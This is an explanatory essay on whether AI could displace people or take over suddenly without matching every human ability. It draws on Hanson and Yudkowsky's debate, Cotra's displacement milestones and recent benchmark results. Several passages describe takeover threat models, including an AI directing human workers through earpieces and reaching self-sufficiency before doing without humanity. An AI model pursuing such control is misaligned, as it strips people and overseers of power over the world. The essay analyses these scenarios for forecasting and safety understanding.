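# Could AI suddenly displace humans without doing everything they do?

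## What it means to replace people in part of a task or in all of it

Automation is the use of machines for work that people used to do. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends it to work that takes thought, and since at least 2008 economists and AI researchers have debated how abruptly this could end people's role in the economy or their control over the world. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks an abrupt change is unlikely. He argues that getting by in the real world takes a great many minor abilities, and that a machine with all of them would no longer be a specialised tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of AI, expects a much more abrupt change. A simpler objection to Hanson is that machines often eliminate human work without copying it, so a system might displace people while lacking many of their abilities.

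### A pharmacy in ten functions

The work of an ordinary pharmacy can be divided into ten functions. Staff judge whether the prescribed medicine and dose suit the patient, count out and label the medicine, spot forged prescriptions, and call the doctor when the instructions make no sense. They also show patients how to take their medicine, calm customers upset by long waits, reorder stock, supervise assistants, and maintain the patient database. The tenth function is typing handwritten prescriptions into the computer.

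Official descriptions of pharmacists' work are just as mixed. O*NET's *Job Duties Custom List 29-1051.00*, from the US government's database of occupations, lists reviewing prescriptions for accuracy, ingredients and suitability. Virginia Career VIEW, a careers site that draws on the same database, adds hiring staff, selling non-pharmaceutical merchandise, troubleshooting databases and training people to use blood pressure devices.

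The core function of a task is the part that people regard as its essence, such as diagnosis in medicine. Here it is the judgement about the patient, though a customer might well say it is the handing over of the pills. A supporting function is a part that the task needs in order to succeed but that nobody thinks of as its essence. A pharmacy that cannot spot forgeries is in trouble however good its judgement about doses. (The US database uses the word "core" more generously. In O*NET's *Task Statements* it covers any task with a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0, so some of the supporting functions here might count as core there.)

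A dispensable function is one that people now perform but that could disappear without spoiling the result that matters to whoever runs the process. Typing up handwritten prescriptions becomes dispensable once doctors send them electronically. Which functions are dispensable depends on who runs the process. An owner who cares only about getting the right medicine out cheaply may think that calming customers is dispensable, and the customers may disagree. If an AI system ran the process, the result that mattered would be whatever that system pursued. Supporting and dispensable functions look much the same to pharmacy staff, who perform both every day. Much of the dispute is about how many seemingly necessary functions are really dispensable.

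A narrow tool is competent at one function or a few related ones, such as reordering stock. A general system is competent at most of the functions people perform, including unfamiliar ones. In a pharmacy, it could handle a kind of forgery that nobody had tried before. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though definitions vary. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, quotes this definition in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence while arguing for clearer milestones. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), an economic study of a world with AGI, uses a definition that covers more work but sets a lower standard of performance. It defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, at any finite cost.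 Under that definition, a machine pharmacist could exist but be too expensive for anyone to use.

### Assistance, gap-filling and removal

"Replacing pharmacists" can mean three quite different changes to this pharmacy.

Under assistance, machines take only supporting functions and people keep the core. Pharmacy is already close to this. NABP's *AI in Pharmacy*, from the US association of pharmacy regulators, lists verifying prescriptions, managing inventory and communicating with patients among the present uses of AI, all under a pharmacist's oversight. University of Utah College of Pharmacy's *Dear Abby, PharmD* (2026), an advice column for people worried about their degree, forecasts that AI will take over dispensing checks and stock while pharmacists spend more time on complex treatment decisions. The machine would then be what economists call a complement, which raises the value of the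 human work beside it. The college trains pharmacists, so it has an obvious interest in that forecast. The regulators' account of what the software does now is better evidence than either body's confidence that pharmacists will stay.

Under gap-filling, machines do the core work and people do whatever the machines cannot yet do. If a program judged every prescription better than any pharmacist, for example, the staff would still detect forgeries, answer the phone and deal with angry customers. The program would substitute for the pharmacist in one function, but the pharmacy could not operate without its staff.

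Under removal, machines do the core of the work and the rest is no longer needed. A warehouse that receives electronic prescriptions and posts the medicine has no counter or queue, so no person or machine there needs to calm impatient customers. *Automated intelligence is not AI* (Grace, 2020) gives a household example. People put a lot of thought into cleaning an oven, identifying the different kinds of dirt and planning how to remove each one. A self-cleaning oven needs none of that thought because it cleans by getting very hot.

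Hanson and those who reason like him have gap-filling in mind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by a research group that studies the future of AI, he separates a few essential core problems from a mass of small messy ones and says that "the game is in doing them all". He would not consider a bee replaced by a device that performs its dance unless the device could also survive in a hive. On this view, a machine that has taken over only the core of a job is still a long way from taking over the whole job. In a 2021 written debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that the impact of AI should therefore show few sharp thresholds, since people will at every point be filling in whatever AI cannot do.

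The opposing side is thinking of removing people from the whole task. Grace applies this idea to kitchens, and Yudkowsky applies it to the whole world. In the same debate, he expected AI to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to "bypass human economies entirely". He readily accepted gap-filling for the years before that, when firms would build industries run mostly by people, with AI doing one thing. The system he expects to bypass human economies is very capable rather than a narrow tool, but it would have no particular reason to learn to run a pharmacy while becoming that capable.

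### Displacement and takeover

Displacement is the loss of people's role in a task, a job or the economy, either because machines do the work or because nobody does it any more. Cotra, in a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, suggests a test by subtraction: take all the people out of a sector and see how far output falls. In every major sector, she writes, the answer is and always has been 100%. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but with no people at all the machines would just sit there. (The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines are complements.)

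She names three points along the way. Machines reach adequacy when they can first produce anything by themselves, and parity when losing them would reduce output more than losing the people would. They reach supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as is already true in chess. The gap-filling pharmacy has not reached even adequacy, because its program judges prescriptions very well but no medicine would leave the building without staff.

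Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control over the world against humans' will. Displacement and takeover can each happen without the other, although people often speak of them as one event.

For displacement without takeover, consider the economy that Restrepo models. Machines come to do all the work on which growth depends, and total output settles into a simple sum:

output = A × (computing power + human labour)

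Here A is a constant, and labour is measured by the computing power that it saves. Computing power keeps growing while the labour term stays fixed. If everyone's work together is worth 10 units of computing power, people earn half of all income when the economy has 10 units of computers, and 1% when it has 990. They may still have jobs and wages, for example in crafts or hospitality, where automation is not worth the computing power. But their share of income heads towards zero, and in that sense they have lost their role in the economy. This happens through markets, in which computers earn what they contribute, without anyone seizing anything. Restrepo assumes AGI and endlessly growing computing power from the start, so the model illustrates what displacement could look like and is not a forecast that it will happen.

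The reverse case comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, in which Cotra and Lee debate when AI could manage without human labour. They consider a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He guesses that it would take tens of millions of workers. Everyone in such a society might have a job, but no human would be in charge. Lee's version assumes the workers are willing, though he doubts that real people would put up with it. The scenario is therefore a takeover in the strict sense only if the AI has some way to make them comply.

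An AI that ruled in this way would still depend on its subjects. To do without them, it would have to be self-sufficient, with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain and expand itself without human work. Cotra regards self-sufficiency as a late milestone that AI would probably have to reach before it could wipe humanity out. Controlling humanity may be much easier.

### What counts as sudden

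"Sudden" also needs a definition, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* has a workable one. A discontinuity is a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its previous trend, and its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate. For example, if prescription-checking programs had been catching two more dangerous errors per thousand each year, and a new program caught twenty more at once, that would be a discontinuity of ten years. Chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five across all technologies, though its search was unfinished.

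Whether displacement looks sudden depends heavily on what one measures. The number of pharmacies with no staff will go from zero to one in a single day. At the previous rate of zero, that counts as infinitely many years of progress, which isn't very informative, and AI Impacts sets such first entries aside. A broader measure, such as the cost of getting the right medicine to a patient, might hardly change that day.

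A jump in ability is also different from a jump in its effects. AI Impacts uses the example of boats, which may improve steadily for generations until one can reach the next island. Life on that island may then change completely, without any jump in boatbuilding. The distinction is useful whether or not AI Impacts is right to doubt that AI will produce a large jump of either kind.

Progress can also be fast without being discontinuous. If AI helps to improve AI, each step makes the next one a little quicker, but no single step breaks the trend. AI Impacts therefore does not strictly count this feedback loop as a discontinuity, though it concedes that a fast enough loop would look much like one to the people living through it. The distinction matters most for takeover, because the group thinks that one party could arguably gain a decisive advantage over all others only through a large discontinuity.

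### The two arguments

Neither argument has a canonical statement, and the versions below combine what several people have said. The first, the whole-task argument, comes mostly from Hanson and Ngo. Its central requirement, which AI Impacts also discusses, is that to replace a human at a task, a system needs some minimum ability on every axis the task involves. Hanson had earlier given reasons for expecting progress to come in small pieces. In conversation notes that Open Philanthropy (2016) published, he observes that a new invention may bring a firm dramatic gains within one industry but tends to have few uses outside it.

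1. Every task that matters consists of a core function and many supporting functions, and it fails or yields far less when any supporting function goes undone.
2. Machines can therefore replace people in a whole task only if they are competent at all of its functions.
3. A system with that competence across the tasks that keep a society running is a general system, and no narrow tool has it.
4. As long as machines lack some of the functions, people fill the gaps, so each new machine ability adds only a little to the total effect.
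5. AI could take over only by replacing people in most of those tasks.

Conclusion: narrow tools cannot suddenly take over, and displacement will be gradual.

Someone who expects a general system to arrive all at once can accept the first three premises and still expect an upheaval. Yudkowsky holds roughly this view.

The removal argument starts from cases like Grace's oven. Its numbering continues from the first argument's, so each premise has its own number.

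6. Many functions that look like supporting functions are in fact dispensable.
7. In enough of the processes that matter, whoever is in charge can redesign the work until only functions that machines can perform are left, and the machines may perform them by quite unhuman methods.
8. A takeover would require command of only some of the work people do, and people could go on doing the rest.
9. Steady progress in ability can cross a threshold beyond which removal, or takeover, becomes possible all at once.

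Conclusion: a system that cannot do everything people do could still displace them, or take over, suddenly.

The removal argument requires less proof, because showing that something could happen takes only one realistic path, while showing that it cannot happen means ruling out all of them. Each side might also be right about a different event. If premise 4 holds for displacement and premises 8 and 9 hold for takeover, people would lose their work slowly but could lose control quickly, while most still had jobs.

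## Why doing a whole task may take many small abilities

The whole-task argument began as an answer to a fear of takeover. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself too quickly for anyone else to keep up. They called this rapid self-improvement "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished their posts, which begin with an imaginary company called UberTool.

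### A company that improves its own tools

UberTool makes tools that help make better tools. Hanson says one type of tool aids another when people use it to improve the other, and this aid can be circular. For example, better steel makes better lathes, better lathes make better engines, and better engines drive bigger steel mills. When the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while. Hanson calls such episodes storms of mutual improvement. They usually run out, and by his count no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

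Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, whose managers believe they can start a burst of rapid improvement by using a set of tools to improve one another. They plan to spend millions on this and keep every important improvement to themselves, though they may sell a few minor patents. By the time they stop, they expect their costs to be so low that they can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the tools would have to be an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains, and he thought even farming was too low a standard.

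The nearest real example Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to build a set of tools that would keep improving one another. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext (the linked text the web depends on). He had seen what computers could do long before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team working on this plan. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

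Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use such tools. Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog that carried the posts, suggested some of what was missing. Engelbart's team had expected people to type on a one-handed keyboard, pressing several keys at once, and hardly anybody wanted to. The project also needed marketing, good timing and managerial talent, and one small research group was unlikely to excel at them all. As in the pharmacy example, the team had mastered the core function but lacked several supporting ones.

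Yudkowsky drew a different lesson. He emphasized what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's mouse makes a programmer a little faster, but it hardly helps anyone invent its successor. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would accumulate advantages faster than human teams with tools.

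Engelbart is a single case, and Yudkowsky's distinction is a good reason not to rely on it heavily. But a system that redesigned itself would still have to find the thousands of small insights. Redesigning itself faster would help only if it could find them without the large community that usually supplies them.

### Why nobody can redesign a city

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large pieces. If the quality of a product depends on a few crucial choices, one competitor can get them right and leave everyone else far behind. If it depends on many small choices, the competitors tend to stay closer together. He thinks minds are of the second kind, and he makes the case with a joke about New York in Overcoming Bias' *Is The City-ularity Near?*

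The joke starts from an estimate that the land around New York, excluding buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. The land is worth so much because of how people have organised themselves on it, and nobody understands that organisation deeply. In the joke, some very clever people discover a mathematical theory of cities and design a perfect one. Everybody moves there. The designers collect trillions and use the money to improve the theory, build a war machine on the same principles and enslave the rest of us.

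Nobody worries about this, because nobody expects a flash of insight to produce a theory of cities. Cities work well mostly because people have got many details right. Each change has costs, and although building on empty land reduces them, the builder still has to know which changes are good. Hanson thinks minds also consist of parts that depend intricately on each other, so nobody ever knows enough to redesign one on a vast scale.

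Hanson repeated the comparison in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, as one of fifteen arguments against a sudden takeover by a single AI project. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the list in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson writes that brains resemble ecosystems, cities and economies in that their architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail", and that in 60 years of AI research a system's high-level architecture had mattered only modestly for its performance. Each argument is about a line long. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites don't support assertions nearly that strong. Muehlhauser agreed, though he considers Hanson among the best-informed critics of the takeover scenario.

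It is easier to experiment on a program than on a city. A developer can copy a program, change the copy and discard it if it does worse, whereas planners have only one New York and cannot rebuild it overnight to test wider pavements. The city comparison therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a designer could improve a program if they had to understand all of it first, but much weaker reason to doubt that trial and error on a huge scale could, since that is how evolution produced minds.

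### The code that hardly ever runs

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson put the same idea in more general terms. He considered tools in the broadest sense, including what people learn at school and on the job, and whatever gives one company or nation an advantage over another. A few tools are useful almost everywhere and a great many are useful for one thing, but he said most of the total value is in the specific ones.

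A made-up example shows why this would make progress gradual. Suppose a firm has one very general tool worth 100, ten fairly general tools worth 20 each, and a thousand specific tools worth 1 each, for a total of 1,300. Even a brilliant invention that doubled the value of the best tool would raise the total by less than 8%.

Hanson offers two pieces of evidence that innovation works this way. Citations to academic papers follow the same distribution in every field, and the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of the total. A record of the best locomotives since about 1800 contains some jumps, but the biggest are a small part of the overall improvement. Neither measures intelligence. Hanson replies that anyone who expects intelligence to be different must think it is fundamentally simple, made of perhaps ten big pieces rather than 100,000 small ones, and he asks why they think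 so. He suspects people get this impression from geniuses. They look at the mathematician John von Neumann and assume that about five things in his head must have been better than in everyone else's.

He then compares the brain to a computer program. Most programs spend nearly all their running time in a small part of their code. A program of 100,000 lines might spend 90% of its time in 100 of them and use the others only occasionally. In a brain, where everything can run at once, the equivalent of those 100 lines would occupy about 90% of the volume. The rest would be small structures for small jobs. A scientist could therefore understand 90% of the brain by volume and still understand very little of what makes it work.

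The figures are an illustration, and nobody has counted the lines in a brain. But the arithmetic of rare cases holds in more ordinary places. Suppose a pharmacy fills 200 prescriptions a day, and that 1,000 different odd things can go wrong, each of them once in 10,000 prescriptions. Any particular oddity will turn up about once in 50 days. Together they turn up 20 times a day:

200 prescriptions × 1,000 oddities × 1/10,000 = 20

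A machine that can handle 900 of the 1,000 still gets stuck twice a day. Its designers could test it for a week, see it do nearly everything, and still be wrong to send the staff home.

### How much of an insect is enough

Hanson tests these ideas on animals, which avoids arguing about human genius. By common estimates, he says, computers passed the processing power of a cockroach long ago and that of a mouse some time later. Yet no machine could do everything either animal does, so processing power was evidently not enough.

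Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI safe, was more hopeful. In a podcast that AI Impacts quotes in a footnote, he guessed that AI systems had reached a sophistication "somewhere in the range of insect abilities". He said he was very unsure and that researchers should study the comparison properly. He thought that if evolution and machine learning are similar procedures, matching insects would be one of the better early signs of AI's progress.

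The two men may have disagreed less than it seems, because Hanson separates doing something a lot like what insects do from doing exactly what they do. A vision program may recognise objects about as well as an insect, but a cockroach uses its vision to steer a particular body through a particular environment very well. How close the program comes to matching the insect depends on how strictly one judges the details.

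When interviewers wondered whether software could match a few of a bee's mental tasks, Hanson answered that an artificial bee would have to survive in a hive. Anything less might be cute, he said, but "it's not doing the bee". He would accept a simulation if it included the main obstacles to an insect's survival, including predators and parasites, and the artificial bee coped with them reliably.

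He also saw a problem with looking for one simple thing that bees can do and AI cannot. Once someone published such a challenge, researchers would work on it and perhaps solve it a month later, and this would repeat endlessly. This implies that no single missing ability has to be hard to add, and that the difficulty is that there are so many of them. His case therefore depends on the abilities having to be found more or less one at a time.

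### Abilities that arrive together

Yudkowsky gave a partial reply in the 2008 debate, where the two sides disagreed about the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat had built EURISKO, a program that could improve itself up to a point. Yudkowsky thought it stopped improving because it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the possibilities when they search for a solution. Lenat concluded that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. He spent the following decades on Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that his staff typed in by hand.

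Hanson defended Lenat on Overcoming Bias. He found it plausible that knowledge mattered more than architecture, which would also make a sudden leap in architecture less of a threat. He summarised Yudkowsky as believing that it is much better for a system to know how to generate specific knowledge from general principles than to be told lots of specific things. A commenter asked whether an AI might skip databases like Cyc and read Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web instead. Hanson expected AIs that could use Cyc to be feasible well before AIs that could use random human writing. Someone replied that this could not be taken for granted.

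Large language models learned from the open web without first being given Cyc, Lenat's hand-built knowledge base. Lenat was right that a system needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong about how it would get it. Yudkowsky correctly expected that nobody would have to spell the knowledge out, but the methods that worked were not the elegant mathematical ones that, in Hanson's summary, he favoured.

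What did the job was training on a very large scale. A language model predicts the next word in a passage, compares its guess with the real one, and adjusts billions of internal numbers slightly so that it would have guessed better. Its training text includes dosing guides, court reports about forged prescriptions, and complaints from people who have stood in queues. The process reduces one overall quantity:

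average error = (share of case 1 × error on case 1) + (share of case 2 × error on case 2) + …

Nobody needs to list the cases or write code for them. Each case contributes to the average, so a single process improves the model at thousands of small things together. This undermines Hanson's argument where the city comparison was weakest. Hanson was probably right that nobody can write down all the details of a mind, but training can produce them without anybody understanding them.

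The same formula gives rare cases very little weight. If errors run from 0 to 1, failing completely at something that makes up one millionth of a model's training text adds only 0.000001 to its average error, so training does almost nothing to correct that failure directly. The model may still handle a rare forgery if it resembles common ones closely enough. Otherwise, somebody has to notice the gap and collect more examples, and the model is again gaining abilities one at a time.

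*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes a similar dispute about the brain. In one group of theories, evolution built much of the brain's machinery in advance, piece by piece. In the opposing group, most of it comes from a general process of learning. Hanson leans towards the first. He says that evolution spent a very long time finding the code for messy special cases, and that no easy learning algorithm will find code that depends on lessons missing from the learner's environment. But an adult brain could be full of specialised parts on either theory. If learning produces most of them, acquiring them could take less work than Hanson thinks, even if he is right about how many there are.

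Hanson's own account of human origins is a case of a few abilities supplying thousands of others. In the interview he says that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees through a few modest improvements, for example in watching others, imitating them and controlling fine movements. These took humans past a threshold, after which they could accumulate inventions culturally, so they didn't have to evolve a separate talent for making fire or sewing furs. Hanson uses this as evidence against any great leap in brain design. A reader commented below the interview that an AI laboratory might cross a similar threshold without noticing, through improvements that were all quite small. Hanson can't answer this with his evidence, because it concerns the size of the causes, not the size of their effects.

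### Separate services and foundation models

In 2019 Eric Drexler published a report that described advanced AI as a collection of services. One service would translate, another would recognise images, and others would test software or ask users what they meant. Together they could do anything a general intelligence could do, including develop new services, but each would have a narrow task and little reason to take over the world. Drexler treated doing a task well and learning to do it well as separate services.

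Hanson welcomed the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?* on Overcoming Bias and quoted its critics at length. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expected separate services to come first, since they need less computing power. But he thought recent AI had shown that a system trained end to end beats one that engineers assemble from designed parts, as had already happened in computer vision and language. Another critic said that if many services needed similar abilities, unifying them would probably be more efficient.

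Hanson answered with an analogy from economics. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies, but most scholars no longer think unregulated firms would grow so large. A firm should make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its main decisions, and otherwise buy it from specialists. Hanson expected AI to divide in much the same way. He wrote that even the best learning systems of the day had a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much larger scope would need a lot more.

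Shah's forecast has proved more accurate. The leading AI systems are now foundation models, which developers train once, at great expense, on a very broad range of material and can then adapt fairly cheaply to many particular tasks. Drexler wrote little about them in his report, which came out just as researchers were starting to adapt general language models in this way.

The difference is mostly cost. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks to automate and a separate system for each costs $1 billion. Firms would start with the most profitable tasks and work down the list, perhaps over decades. Now suppose a foundation model costs $600 billion and adapting it to any one task costs $100 million. Automating the first task would cost $600.1 billion, but automating the other 999 would cost less than $100 billion in total. Automation could then go from almost nothing to almost everything soon after somebody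 finished the model.

These numbers exaggerate the effect, because generality comes in degrees. Developers have released a series of models, each rather more general than the last and each good enough to sell. How abrupt the change is therefore depends on the gap between a model that can automate a few valuable tasks and one that can automate nearly all of them. Part of Drexler's picture also still holds, because a small specialised model is cheaper to run than a large general one, which gives firms a reason to sell narrow services. But many of these services will be built from the same few foundation models, and when one of those models gains an ability, all the services built from it can gain that ability at about the same time.

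### The forecast and the rare cases

Hanson said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, noted that AI researchers were estimating about 50 years, and thought this gap explained much of Hanson's disagreement with people who worried about AI. Hanson distrusted the shorter estimate because people are overconfident about things they imagine in the abstract. He preferred to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years. He had also studied ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of American jobs were, and found that what made a job easy to automate had barely changed in two decades.

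He considered past experience a good guide only as long as the problems, tools and incentives stay similar. Foundation models look like a change in those conditions, because progress in 20 separate specialties is a poor guide to the future once a single method starts to advance all of them. More recent forecasts have also tended to underestimate the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that AI experts had expected progress to be slower than it was, and people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting had expected it to be slower still. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly the heads of AI companies, and only by a little. Eighteen months of results can't refute a forecast about centuries, but a century now looks much too long.

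Hanson has since restated his position in terms of economic history. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition some time in the next few centuries that lasts roughly a decade, after which the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. The reply objects that past growth cannot rule out a new kind of event, and that one should reason from what the AI would be able to do. A decade may be slow compared with "foom", but it might not seem gradual to a pharmacist halfway through a career. Most of the twelve posts Hanson published between 18 September and 26 October 2026 are about culture and morality, and only one, "Don't Other AIs", has AI in its title.

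The claim about rare cases does not depend on the forecast. Engineers have to deal with a pharmacy's thousand oddities whether they write a thousand programs or train one model, and the training formula gives a reason to expect the cases left unhandled to be strange. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and that no single scale can measure it. On this view, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and such a failure would not prove that a system lacked general intelligence. Nor would an excellent score on one kind of test prove that it could do anything else.

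Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a related claim in 2026 about the work that falls between tasks. He expects people to hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify, and to keep what he calls the interstitial tasks, which are hard to formalise but essential. Unlike Hanson's small abilities, which seldom come up in a job, these tasks may come up every hour, but a training process can still miss them because nobody has ever written them down.

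The reply from general training is thus consistent with the claim that only a general system could replace people in whole tasks across the economy, but it removes Hanson's main reason for thinking that such a system must be far off.

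## Whether current AI can do whole jobs, supporting parts included

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tried the same model and five others on its own staff's ordinary work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

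The results are compatible because some tests measure an isolated ability under clean conditions, while others require a complete piece of work that somebody would pay for. If the whole-task argument is right, scores should be much higher on isolated abilities than on complete work, and most of the failures should be in supporting functions.

### Long tasks with checkable answers

The best-known measure of isolated ability is the time horizon, from the evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents attempt the same tasks, six times each. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which has roughly this form:

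chance of success = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^b)

T is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the value of T at which the model's chance of success is one half. The horizon therefore measures how hard a task the model can do. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

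A model that succeeds only half the time is not much use to an employer. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short. It expects them to follow a similar trend, so they may be growing just as fast from a much lower start. The chance of success also differs between tasks of similar length. On tasks near the 50% horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

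The second limitation is that METR's tasks have answers a program can score. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas in most jobs somebody has to work out what the client wants and then decide whether the result is any good. METR's staff do this supporting work before the model starts. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The figure is closer to what a new employee could do in eight hours than to what someone who knows the project could do, and it covers only a few fields. Agents also did worse on messier tasks.

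METR has begun to test models on work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the best models a year earlier were clearly below it.

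The time horizon is less exact than it looks. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive but doesn't affect the recent growth.

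Benchmarks may overstate AI's abilities even more for work inside companies. OpenAI and Google have both published data on how their models do on their own staff's tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these results with horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By OpenAI's ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of eight hours would manage tasks of only about 15 minutes in OpenAI's real work. The companies may not have defined tasks or success as METR does, so the exact ratios are not very reliable, but it is hard to explain such a large gap by definitions alone.

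### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A worker who can do something hard may still be unreliable at something easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

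*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which gives credit only for consistently correct answers across repeats and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%.

Repetition alone would produce most of that fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The top five also gave at least one right answer in every family, so they apparently had the necessary abilities but sometimes failed to use them.

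Slips of this kind are easier to fix than missing abilities. A firm can run the model three times and take the majority answer, which would cut a random error rate of 3% to about 0.3%. But repetition does not help with a question that the model always gets wrong. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of reading land changes from satellite images, measures both kinds of failure. Claude Opus 5.5 got 193 of 226 questions right on all three passes, ten right twice, three right once, and 20 wrong every time. A majority vote would correct only ten of the 33 questions it missed at least once.

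Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers in their test involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. A model running a pharmacy might calculate a dose correctly but misread the box. The test doesn't measure how often this would happen, because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong. They also tested single answers without outside tools, whereas a real pharmacy would have a barcode scanner.

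### Complete pieces of work

Freelance projects are convenient for testing complete work, because a client has already described the job and paid a professional for it. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 of them from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product, which human judges compare with the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

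When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to Anthropic's own comparisons, cited in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). The same comparisons put Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

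The change greatly reduces the cost of each acceptable result. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the professionals charged. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same spending, the cost would be about $360. That is cheaper than a professional, provided that telling the good results from the bad ones costs little.

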